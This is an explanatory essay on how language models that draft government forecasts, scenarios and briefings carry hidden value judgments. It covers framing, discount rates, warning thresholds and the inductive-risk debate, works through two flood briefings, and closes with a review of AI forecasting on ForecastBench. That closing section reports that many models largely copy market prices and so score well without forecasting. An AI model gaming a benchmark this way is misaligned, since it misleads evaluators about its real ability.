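# Value-laden framing in forecasts, scenarios and policy options drafted by language models

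## What do governments ask language models to draft?

Officials in many governments now use language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to a written request, to draft forecasts, scenarios, lists of policy options and the briefings that present them to ministers or mayors. These documents read as factual, but they rest partly on value judgments, such as whose losses count and how far ahead to look. Civil servants have always made such judgments while drafting. When a model writes the first version, some of the judgments come from the model, and the official who signs the document may not notice.

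Values enter a language model while its developer builds it. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. At this stage the model can continue almost any passage, but it is an unreliable assistant, so the developer tunes it. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers of that sort. Some developers also write down rules or ideals and train the model to follow them, as Anthropic does with the "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI does with its "Model Spec". *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's sketch of an ideal character with OpenAI's more explicit directions about behaviour and about whose instructions take priority.

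People make choices at each of these stages. The choice of training texts affects how often the model is trained on descriptions of floods as bad luck and how often as bad planning. The people who compare answers apply their own sense of balance, and the people who write the rules decide when a model should decline to take sides. The result can lean one way even if none of them has a political aim. Frazier and Reddie describe the process as informal, still changing and controlled by a small number of engineers at a few companies, and they note that no law requires those companies to disclose the main things that shape a model's character. An official therefore has nowhere to look up why a model put one option first.

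### Forecasts, scenarios, option sets and briefings

If a city's river floods more often than it used to, the mayor's staff might ask a model for several quite different things.

Governments might ask for a forecast, which gives a probability or a number for an event whose outcome people will later observe. For example, a forecast might say, "There is a 30% chance that the river will overtop the embankment before the end of 2030." At the start of 2031, anyone can check whether the river overtopped it.

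A scenario describes one possible future. Planners use it to test their plans and do not present it as the most likely outcome. In one scenario for the city, it is 2045, two large insurers have stopped covering riverside homes, and the city has lost the taxes it would need to rebuild. Nobody can score this against events as they can the 30% forecast. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) makes a similar distinction in *From Prediction to Foresight*. In her account, prediction works out how a system will probably develop and can yield one likely outcome, while foresight explores a range of possible futures and openly brings in values by discussing which of them would be most desirable.

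An option set is the list of courses of action that a draft gives a decision-maker. For the city, the options might be to raise the embankment, buy out the lowest-lying houses, pay for pumps and a warning system, or leave things as they are. A busy mayor will seldom pick an option that isn't on the list. Frazier and Reddie suspect that a congressional office could overlook different options depending on whose model it uses, but they don't test this.

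The briefing condenses all this into a few pages for somebody with little time, and often ends with a recommendation. In British government, officials who want a minister's decision send a briefing of this kind, called a "submission".

### Normative assumptions and frames

A normative assumption is a judgment about what is good, fair or important that a draft relies on, whether stated or not. Suppose the model ranks the city's options by the value of the property each one protects per pound spent. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the ranking relies on the assumption that a house worth twice as much deserves twice the protection, and it will tend to direct money to the expensive side of the river. Ranking the options by the number of people who stay dry would rely on a different normative assumption.

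Wording can carry a judgment even when the numbers stay fixed. Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in logically equivalent words that invite different choices. The standard demonstration comes from two psychologists, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 people to imagine the United States preparing for "an unusual Asian disease" that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes:

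- Under Program A, "200 people will be saved".
- Under Program B, there is a one-third probability that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody will.

Of these respondents, 72% chose the certain option, A. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes put as deaths:

- Under Program C, "400 people will die".
- Under Program D, there is a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that 600 will.

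C is the same programme as A, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 dead, and D is the same as B. Only 22% chose C.

The programmes also have the same average outcome, because a third of 600 is 200. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life affects them a little less than the one before. If *v* is the value that a person puts on an outcome, then *v*(200 saved) is more than a third of *v*(600 saved), so people prefer the certain rescue to the gamble. For the same reason, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people gamble to avoid a certain 400. People also give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities, which makes a certain rescue even more attractive and a certain loss even more repellent. The wording sets the reference point, which is 600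 deaths when outcomes are described as people saved and no deaths when they are described as people dying.

The respondents were students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia who filled in short questionnaires in class, so the percentages should not be applied to cabinet decisions. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and other researchers have since put similar questions to politicians. For the flooding city, the equivalent would be to describe the same embankment either as keeping 9,000 of 10,000 riverside homes dry or as leaving 1,000 to flood.

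Emphasis framing is looser and steers judgment through the choice of which facts, causes or considerations to stress or omit. One briefing on the floods opens with heavier rainfall, another with the permits the city granted for building on the flood plain. Both may be true, but the first leads readers towards pumps and walls, and the second towards planning rules and perhaps an official's resignation. This kind of frame is harder to catch because a reader of the rainfall briefing has to know about the permits already, whereas a careful reader of the disease problem can subtract 200 from 600 and recover the other version.

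### What officials use now

The clearest published instructions for such drafting are in *Instant Scenarios*, a guide from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. The European Parliament's July 2025 briefing on generative AI in foresight links to it. Two observatory staff members each had a strategy meeting coming up and only minutes for a process that normally takes weeks. They mapped their situation by hand and then gave a chatbot seven prompts.

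For the flooding city, the first prompt would describe the city government, the bodies it deals with directly (insurers, the regional water authority) and the wider forces (climate, elections). The second would ask for the most important objectives of the city's strategy. The third would ask which changes among the bodies the city deals with could disrupt those objectives, and the fourth would ask for the most surprising and impactful changes in the wider world. The fifth would have the model combine these into four contrasting stories with catchy names. The sixth would ask for two questions that each story raises for the city today, and the seventh would have it put everything into a table with rows for opportunities, threats and changes to the city's activities.

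The OECD staff describe a division of labour in which people do the analytical and strategic thinking and the model turns their notes into digestible text: "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you". Their prompts don't entirely follow this division. The second, third and fourth all ask the model to decide what is most important or most surprising, and a judgment of importance is normative. The staff tell users to correct each reply before going on and to add items from their own research, but users are less likely to notice a missing item than a bad one. The staff wrote for experienced practitioners and warn about bias. They consider the results adequate for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but unfit for official publication without thorough review.

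In Britain the best-known tool was Redbox, a secure chatbot for civil servants. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, officials used it for tasks such as summarising long documents and drafting briefing notes. *Building better government*, a page from the government's own AI team, reports that it reached over 6,000 users and 1.3 million messages. The team retired it in 2025, once departments had Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. By then the Department for Business and Trade had built its own version, which Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, present as a set of tools for particular tasks. One tool checks submissions before they go to ministers. A policy adviser praised it as "an independent pair of eyes", though it is independent only of the official who wrote the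 submission, not of the people who trained the model.

That matters because ministers and senior officials question submissions partly to bring out the trade-offs in the advice. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, strongly favours using these tools but warns that a model's first draft may implicitly rank some political principles above others. If the official does not check for this, the advice can rest on assumptions that the minister would reject.

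Two other British tools are used earlier in the process. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. For a review of the water industry, it sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. F1 scores, a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, give a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so it sorts about as consistently as people do. Demand currently exceeds capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026)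 gives 2027 as the planned date for a full rollout across departments.

Parlex searches the record of parliamentary debates and questions, and a language model summarises what it finds. *Parlex*, the official transparency record published by the science and technology department (DSIT) and dated December 2025, lists ministerial briefings and debate preparation among the tool's uses. Teams that steer bills through parliament also use it to gauge how members feel about a policy. Government pages differ on whether this is forecasting. The DSIT record describes Parlex as a research tool that is not intended to predict the outcome of bills. Another page, *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, promises insight into how parliament might react to a new policy "if it were debated tomorrow". To an official, a statement that a bill will meet "strong resistance" reads like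 a forecast, but it gives no probability, so nobody can later mark it right or wrong.

American states have similar tools. California made an assistant named Poppy generally available to its employees in September 2025, and a month later North Dakota's Legislative Council began using AI to help summarise bills, as Frazier and Reddie report. A Singaporean tool, Ideathon, comes closer to producing sets of policy options. The Institute for Government reports that officials use it to generate ideas and can adjust how creative its answers are.

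Much less is public about what officials type. Marsh (2026) investigated this for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. The magazine *New Scientist* had obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, a British technology secretary, put to ChatGPT. In one, he asked why small and medium businesses were so slow to adopt AI, wording that presupposes they are slow and implies they should adopt it faster. The government refused broader requests for prompts as "vexatious". In Germany, the digital minister Karsten Wildberger told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot, asking it to structure his thoughts and add two or three ideas. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

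Asked in April 2026 whether the British science department had used AI to help draft legislation or policy, a junior minister told parliament that officials use approved tools such as Copilot across their work and that ministers had not used AI for such drafting (Narayan, 2026, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). The minister did not say whether officials had. After a freedom of information request, Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November 2026 that the Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what a model produces. Governments have written rules for these tools, but a rule about checking drafts is hard to enforce without knowing which drafts a model helped to write.

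Records are also missing for the most famous suspected case. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on a long list of countries, oddly including high rates for very poor countries that buy little from the United States. Outside observers worked out a simple formula that would produce the numbers. Several chatbots offered the same formula when people asked them how to fix trade deficits, though they warned that it was crude and risky. Marsh thinks officials probably took the chatbots' answer, but concedes that this is "admittedly unprovable". That caveat is right, because an official in a hurry could have reached so simple a formula unaided, or found it in the same writing from which the chatbots learned it. Settling the question would require the officials' own drafts and chat records.

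## Where do value judgments enter a forecast, a scenario or a list of options?

Without officials' chat records, outsiders can rarely tell which judgments a model supplied in a particular case, but they can work out which judgments such a draft requires. Suppose an official in the flooding city types, "Draft a one-page briefing on options for dealing with the river." That request leaves at least nine choices open, and the model's draft will settle any that the official doesn't: what the problem is, which outcomes to measure, whose outcomes count, what to compare them with, how far ahead to look, how heavily to discount the future, which options to include, how probable a disaster must be before it deserves a warning, and which words to use.

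### From the problem to the list of options

The problem definition comes first and limits everything after it. If the problem is how to protect riverside homes, walls and pumps are the natural answers, and moving people away looks like defeat. Moving people becomes one option among several if the problem is instead how to reduce the harm from floods. Choosing between these definitions is a value judgment that measuring the river can't settle.

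The drafter then picks the outcomes to measure. Property damage is easy to include because it is already measured in pounds, but floods also close schools and make people ill. Broader measures involve judgments too. Elliott points out in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, a survey of the philosophical debate, that terms such as "well-being", "poverty" and "cost of living" have normative judgments built into their definitions. Stating the definition openly helps only partly. An economist can say exactly how she calculates gross domestic product, but her decision to use it instead of the UN's Human Development Index, which also covers health and education, is still a value judgment.

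The drafter also decides whose outcomes count. A higher embankment in the city may push water onto a village downstream, and the analysis includes that damage only if the drafter sets its boundary wide enough. The drafter can also give different weights to people inside the boundary. The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for comparing policy options, includes "welfare weights" that make a pound count for more when it goes to a poorer household. The weight is the median income divided by the household's income, raised to a power that expresses how much inequality matters. That power is currently 1.3, and *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends 1.25. For a household on half the median income, the current weight is 2 to the power of 1.3, or about 2.5, so £1,000 of flood damage counts as roughly £2,500. Leaving the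 weights out is also a value judgment, because it assumes that £1,000 matters equally to everyone.

The baseline is what the drafter compares each option with. Suppose floods now cost the city £5 million a year on average and will cost £8 million a year by 2050 if nobody acts, but a higher embankment would hold the cost at £5 million. In 2050 the embankment would save £3 million a year compared with not building it, but nothing compared with today's cost. Economists usually prefer the comparison with not building, though a drafter can report either one truthfully.

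Value judgments can also enter a list of options through what is left out. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) explains that, under the Green Book, analysts apply the discount rate to the costs and benefits of shortlisted options. An option dropped earlier never reaches that stage. When a model returns four options, the shortlisting has already happened and the official hasn't seen it. The city could also stop granting building permits on the flood plain, or pay farmers upstream to let their fields flood. These options may be missing because they would cost too much, or because they would be unpopular, which is for a politician to judge.

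### How much does the future count?

A drafter can reverse a recommendation by changing only the time horizon. An embankment might cost £40 million and prevent £2 million of damage a year. With future savings discounted at 3% a year, the first 20 years of savings are worth about £30 million today, which is less than the embankment costs, but the first 50 years are worth about £51 million, which is more. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years, a cutoff that is partly a convention.

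The discount rate has an even larger effect on distant losses. Analysts find the present value of a sum by dividing it by (1 + *r*) to the power of *t*, where *r* is the yearly rate and *t* the number of years. For damage of £100 million in 50 years:

- At 1.4%, the present value is £100 million ÷ 1.014^50, which is £100 million ÷ 2.00, or about £50 million.
- At 3.5%, it is £100 million ÷ 1.035^50, which is £100 million ÷ 5.58, or about £18 million.

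If the city could prevent that damage by spending £30 million today, the project would pass a cost-benefit test at the lower rate and fail it at the higher one. Both rates were chosen deliberately. The economist Nicholas Stern used about 1.4% in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, and 3.5% was the British government's standard rate for more than twenty years.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) shows how officials built the 3.5%:

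*r* = δ + *L* + μ*g* = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

Here δ is pure time preference, or society's impatience to have benefits sooner. *L* allows for catastrophes that would upset any plan. *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Together, μ and *g* reflect the expectation that people will be richer in future and so gain less from an extra pound.

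One of these ingredients, growth, is a forecast that events can prove wrong. Researchers can measure how impatient people are, but not whether a government ought to share that impatience when the people who bear the loss are not yet born. Stern thought it ethically indefensible to apply pure time preference to a decision that irreversibly moves a lot of wealth from the future to the present. In response, HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance has analysts run a second calculation, with δ set to zero, for any proposal with a horizon of more than 50 years. Published estimates of μ run from 1.0 to 1.5. At 1.5, the rate becomes 4.5% and the £100 million shrinks to £11 million.

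The way a drafter classifies a harm also affects how much it counts. The same guidance sets a separate discount rate of 1.5% for health, on the grounds that an extra year of life doesn't lose value as incomes rise. Both rates fall slightly after year 30. On the official schedule, £100 million of harm in year 50 counts as £19.7 million if the drafter classes it as damage to property and £49.6 million if it is classed as damage to health.

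Freeman and Groom recommend a standard discount rate of 3%, with 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparations, whose benefits are greatest when society is in severe trouble. They would drop the separate health rate and instead let the monetary value of health rise over time. They expect this to make little difference to the results. The government has since lowered the headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026). If a language model was trained before the change, most of the British appraisals in its training data will use 3.5%, and it may well keep using that rate unless the official supplies the new guidance.

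Freeman and Groom also want to drop the second calculation with δ at zero. They think a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that analysts on long projects should set out the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year so that people can discuss fairness separately. This separation is reasonable in a long appraisal, but anyone condensing it to a single page will probably cut the year-by-year figures first, leaving the minister with one number.

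### When does a probability deserve a warning?

Forecasters estimate how likely a flood is, but someone still has to decide whether it is likely enough to warn people. That decision depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed flood.

Let *p* be the probability of the flood, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed disaster. If the city warns, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the warning is wasted whenever no flood comes. If it stays silent, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Warning is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

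*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed disaster costs 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. A forecast of 20% therefore supports a warning in the first case and silence in the second. (The formula treats a correct warning as free and fully effective. Real warnings are neither, which moves the threshold but doesn't remove the need to weigh one mistake against the other.)

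Two officials who agree on every fact about the river could still disagree about whether to issue a flood warning, because one thinks mainly of residents drowning and the other of closed shops and people who will ignore the next alarm. A model that drafts a warning when the forecast gives a 20% chance of flooding has in effect treated a missed flood as more than four times as bad as a false alarm, though the official using it may never have told it how bad each error would be.

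Word choice can decide a question before anyone does the calculations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "unlikely" for probabilities of up to 33%. A 20% chance can therefore be described as "unlikely" or as "one in five". Words such as "resilient", "vulnerable" and "affordable" both describe and judge. Whether something is "affordable", for example, depends on what else the money could buy. Moving people off a flood plain can be called "managed retreat" or "abandonment".

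### The argument from inductive risk

Many scientists would reply that they can keep values out of their own part of the work. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal. Elliott quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's version, in which the judgments involved in evaluating and accepting results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". Scientists may still let values guide which questions they study.

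The best-known objection is the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, put it roughly like this:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
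4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We rightly demand far more certainty that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. The warning formula is a numerical version of the fourth step.

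He avoided the easier argument that scientists use values to choose their problems, because opponents could reply that those choices come before the science starts. That reply doesn't help a minister, who receives the choice of problem and the findings together.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her example is a set of studies that tested whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some untreated animals get cancer too, so the scientists must decide how large a difference between the groups counts as a real effect. A stricter standard makes them less likely to judge a harmless chemical dangerous, but more likely to judge a dangerous one safe. They can reduce both errors only with a better test, such as one with more animals. Similar choices arise when scientists select a method,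 describe ambiguous data and interpret the results. A flood forecaster makes one when deciding whether to count a doubtful high-water mark from a century ago as evidence of a real flood, and that decision changes the forecast probability before anyone compares it with a threshold.

Douglas separates a direct role for values, as when scientists refuse to experiment on people without consent, from an indirect role, in which they weigh the consequences of error when the evidence leaves room for doubt. A value judgment is never evidence that a claim is true. A forecaster may therefore demand stronger evidence before calling land safe from flooding, but may not lower the flood probability because the city wants to sell the land.

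The argument applies whether or not a language model believes anything. If a briefing contains the sentence "The embankment is safe" and the sentence is wrong, the people who rely on it face the same consequences whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Can the drafter leave the judgment to the minister?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor may want to give it to a child and a vet to a pet monkey, and the evidence might be strong enough to justify giving it to the monkey but not to the child. A single verdict of "accepted" can't suit both decisions, but if the scientist reports the probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against what is at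 stake.

Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that to report a probability of 20% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He added that they still could not show that Rudner was right to describe scientists as accepting and rejecting hypotheses.

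Jeffrey's proposal works well as practical advice for forecasts. A drafter could write, "The chance of a flood is 20%, so a warning makes sense if you think a missed flood would be more than four times as bad as a false alarm." This is short and leaves the minister to judge how bad each error would be. It doesn't show how the forecaster treated the old high-water mark, but it removes the largest value judgment from the draft.

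Often nobody can defend a precise probability. For such cases, Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, recommends hedging. Scientists can give a range, run several models, say only that an outcome is possible, or make a claim conditional ("if we accept these error rates, then ..."). Betz wants elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, to set a society's goals. The same concern applies to a small group of engineers at AI companies.

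Douglas objected that even a statement of uncertainty might be wrong, so somebody must still judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic", and the remaining doubt then does not affect any decision. His model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which lists six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and the form of claim that suits each. Authors who know only the order of magnitude, for example, report only that.

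Betz is right that a sufficiently modest claim can be practically certain. But in climate research, his own example, scientists also make choices that depend on values before anyone words a finding. Elliott cites the philosopher Kristen Intemann's point that scientists who tune a climate model to predict local rainfall as well as possible may have to give up some accuracy on global temperature. Which of these matters more depends on what people need the model for. *Science is not value free* (2024), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, accepts that researchers should guard against confirmation bias but calls the idea that they don't care about their results "bizarre".

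Values have an even larger role in integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified economy and a simplified climate to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided. Users have to choose a discount rate, which can dominate the result. When the economist William Nordhaus put Stern's near-zero time preference into his own model, the best path cut emissions far more steeply than under his usual assumptions. The discount rate also shapes climate scenarios. At a high rate, expensive work in 2080 looks cheap today, so the least-cost path tends to put off cuts and rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. A reader who sees only the scenario may mistake the delay for a finding about technology. Climate economists have argued about these settings in public for two decades. Other researchers can change a rate and rerun the model, but an official who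 gets a scenario from a chatbot usually has no such setting to inspect.

The two replies would be hard to fit on one page. Betz's sample speech by a "frank scientist" to policymakers runs to more than 200 words, though it covers only two options and uses letters in place of the actual consequences. A one-page briefing has room for perhaps 450 words, and the city has at least four options. Elliott notes that heavily hedged claims are of limited use to policymakers, which makes deciding how much to hedge a value judgment too. Betz acknowledges the worry that people will ignore very careful advice, and fairly objects that those who raise it give little detailed evidence. Even so, a one-page briefing has to leave something out. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers can't avoid value judgments, for practical reasons that include the form in which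 they must report.

The inductive risk argument for value judgments may not apply to some documents. John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, treats inductive risk as a matter of what scientists owe the people they communicate with, and concludes that the argument doesn't apply to public communication, where there are ethical reasons to keep such judgments out. A submission to a minister is hardly public communication in this sense. It has one known reader with one decision to make, so its drafter can foresee the consequences of a mistake fairly well.

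Both replies have a more serious limit: they deal only with claims that are in the text. A drafter can attach a probability to a flood and a condition to a present value, but neither helps with an option the drafter left out or a village outside the boundary. Jeffrey and Betz therefore give good advice on writing the forecast in a briefing, but much less on choosing what else to include.

### Two accurate drafts on one flood

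Suppose a minister must decide what to fund, and the city's officials have established the following facts. There is a 20% chance that the river will overtop the embankment within ten years. The chance was 40% in 1990, before the city built the present embankment, and 10% in 2010, before rainfall increased. A flood would reach 1,000 of the 10,000 riverside homes, cause £90 million of damage and force 2,400 people out for months, most of them tenants without contents insurance. Raising the embankment would cost £40 million, prevent an average of £2 million of damage a year for 50 years, and send more water towards 40 homes downstream. Pumps and a warning system would cost £8 million and prevent £0.8 million of damage a year for 20 years. Buying out the 1,000 homes would cost £250 million. Both drafts discount future savings at 3%, and the letters mark where they differ.

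The first draft leads to the pumps:

> The issue is how to limit flood damage within this year's budget (a). Overtopping is unlikely (b), at 20% over ten years, and only half as probable as in 1990 (c). A flood would cause £90 million of damage to property (d). Raising the embankment would cost £40 million, prevent damage worth £30 million over 20 years (e), and send more water towards 40 homes downstream (f). Pumps and a warning system would cost £8 million and prevent damage worth £12 million. The city could also leave things as they are (g). A risk of this size does not justify major works (h), and we recommend the pumps.

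The second leads to the embankment:

> The issue is how to keep riverside families safe (a). There is a one-in-five chance (b) that the river will overtop the embankment within ten years, twice the chance in 2010 (c). A flood would force 2,400 people out of their homes for months (d), most of them tenants with no contents insurance (f). Raising the embankment would cost £40 million and prevent damage worth £51 million over 50 years (e). The city could instead buy out the 1,000 homes for £250 million, or leave residents exposed (g). A risk this large calls for action now (h), and we recommend raising the embankment.

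| Judgment | Draft for the pumps | Draft for the embankment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Problem definition | Limiting damage within a budget | Keeping families safe |
| (b) Evaluative words | "Unlikely" | "One-in-five chance" |
| (c) Baseline | 1990, so the risk has halved | 2010, so the risk has doubled |
| (d) Outcomes measured | Damage to property | People forced out of their homes |
| (e) Time horizon | 20 years | 50 years |
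| (f) Whose outcomes count | Households downstream | Uninsured tenants |
| (g) Options admitted | Pumps, so the embankment looks expensive | A buyout, so the embankment looks cheap |
| (h) Threshold for acting | Above 20% | Below 20% |

An official who checked every figure would approve both drafts. Both use the same discount rate, so a rule fixing that rate would not have removed the difference between them. A minister who reads the first draft can at least ask what happens after year 20, because it states the time horizon. Nothing in the second would prompt the minister to ask about the 40 homes downstream or the pumps, which cost a fifth as much as the embankment.

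## How accurate are language models' forecasts, and what does accuracy leave open?

Both flood drafts took the 20% chance of overtopping from the city's officials, but an official could also ask a model for that number. Researchers have tested models on thousands of forecasting questions, and the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. The tests don't measure most of the judgments the two drafts differed on, such as whose losses to count.

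### Scoring a forecast

A single flood can't show whether 20% was a good forecast, because a forecaster who says 20% expects a flood one time in five. Researchers therefore average over many questions, usually with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if no flood comes and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if one does. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

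Forecasters get their best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by reporting 20%. Rounding down to 0% would worsen the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% to be safe would worsen it to 0.25.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes a "Brier Index" because squared probabilities are hard to picture. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always answering 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6%, but this isn't the share of questions the forecaster got right.

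### How ForecastBench works

When researchers test a model on past events, its training data may already include the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using only questions about events that were still in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the test as a continuous competition, with 500 new questions every two weeks.

Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated statistics. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which combine many people's bets or estimates into a probability. One was whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026. Each type counts for half of the overall score.

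Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, some harder than others, so the institute adjusts each score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the score that the market price would have earned. If a model gives an event a 70% probability, the market price implies 60% and the event happens, the model scores 0.09, the market scores 0.16, and the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative number means the model beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster.

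Superforecasters, people selected for an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, provide the human standard for comparison. In July 2024, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 of them for nine days and gave each one 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the superforecasters could read one another's reasoning and discuss it. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and the researchers scored the median. They also surveyed 500 members of the public.

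### From a clear gap to parity

In that first comparison, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The model was given the market prices, but the superforecasters still led by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance.

By October 2025, the best models forecast more accurately than the public but less accurately than superforecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Assuming a linear trend, they expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026. Early in 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues moved that estimate to May 2027.

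Models caught up with superforecasters sooner than either estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. These questions often concern one-off events, so they are arguably a better test of judgment than dataset questions, where a model can look up how often something has happened before.

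"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the test found no good evidence of a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. For Cassi's system, the *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

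Cassi's system also does more than a general assistant that an official might use. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters what it finds, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review the reasoning. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

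### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the July claim in *Not So Fast*, mainly because the institute compares improving models with a human record from 2024. These models and the superforecasters have never answered the same questions, so the institute compares them through the difficulty adjustment, which it acknowledges grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The first point is overstated, since Karger and colleagues let them confer for roughly half of the nine days. But superforecasters normally revise their forecasts as news arrives, and in this study they couldn't do so after the round closed.

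The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but doesn't appear to have published its results by early December.

A second complaint is that models may be copying market prices, which can earn a good score without any forecasting. In the main competition, participants see each market question with the market's price from about ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices (the maximum is 1), and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

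Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared each of 527 entries with the market price to see how far this problem extends. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few of so many entries will look good by luck.

Without that correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median beat the price. Dominus argues that both deserve an uncorrected test because others had singled them out beforehand. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was leading on the same leaderboard, perhaps partly by luck.

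The complaint about copying also applies to the superforecasters, who saw market prices too. One of them wrote that the price of 36% was "about right". But on the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003 (lower is better), so their forecasts added information to the price. Cassi's system may have done the same, but the evidence suggests that most other entries did not.

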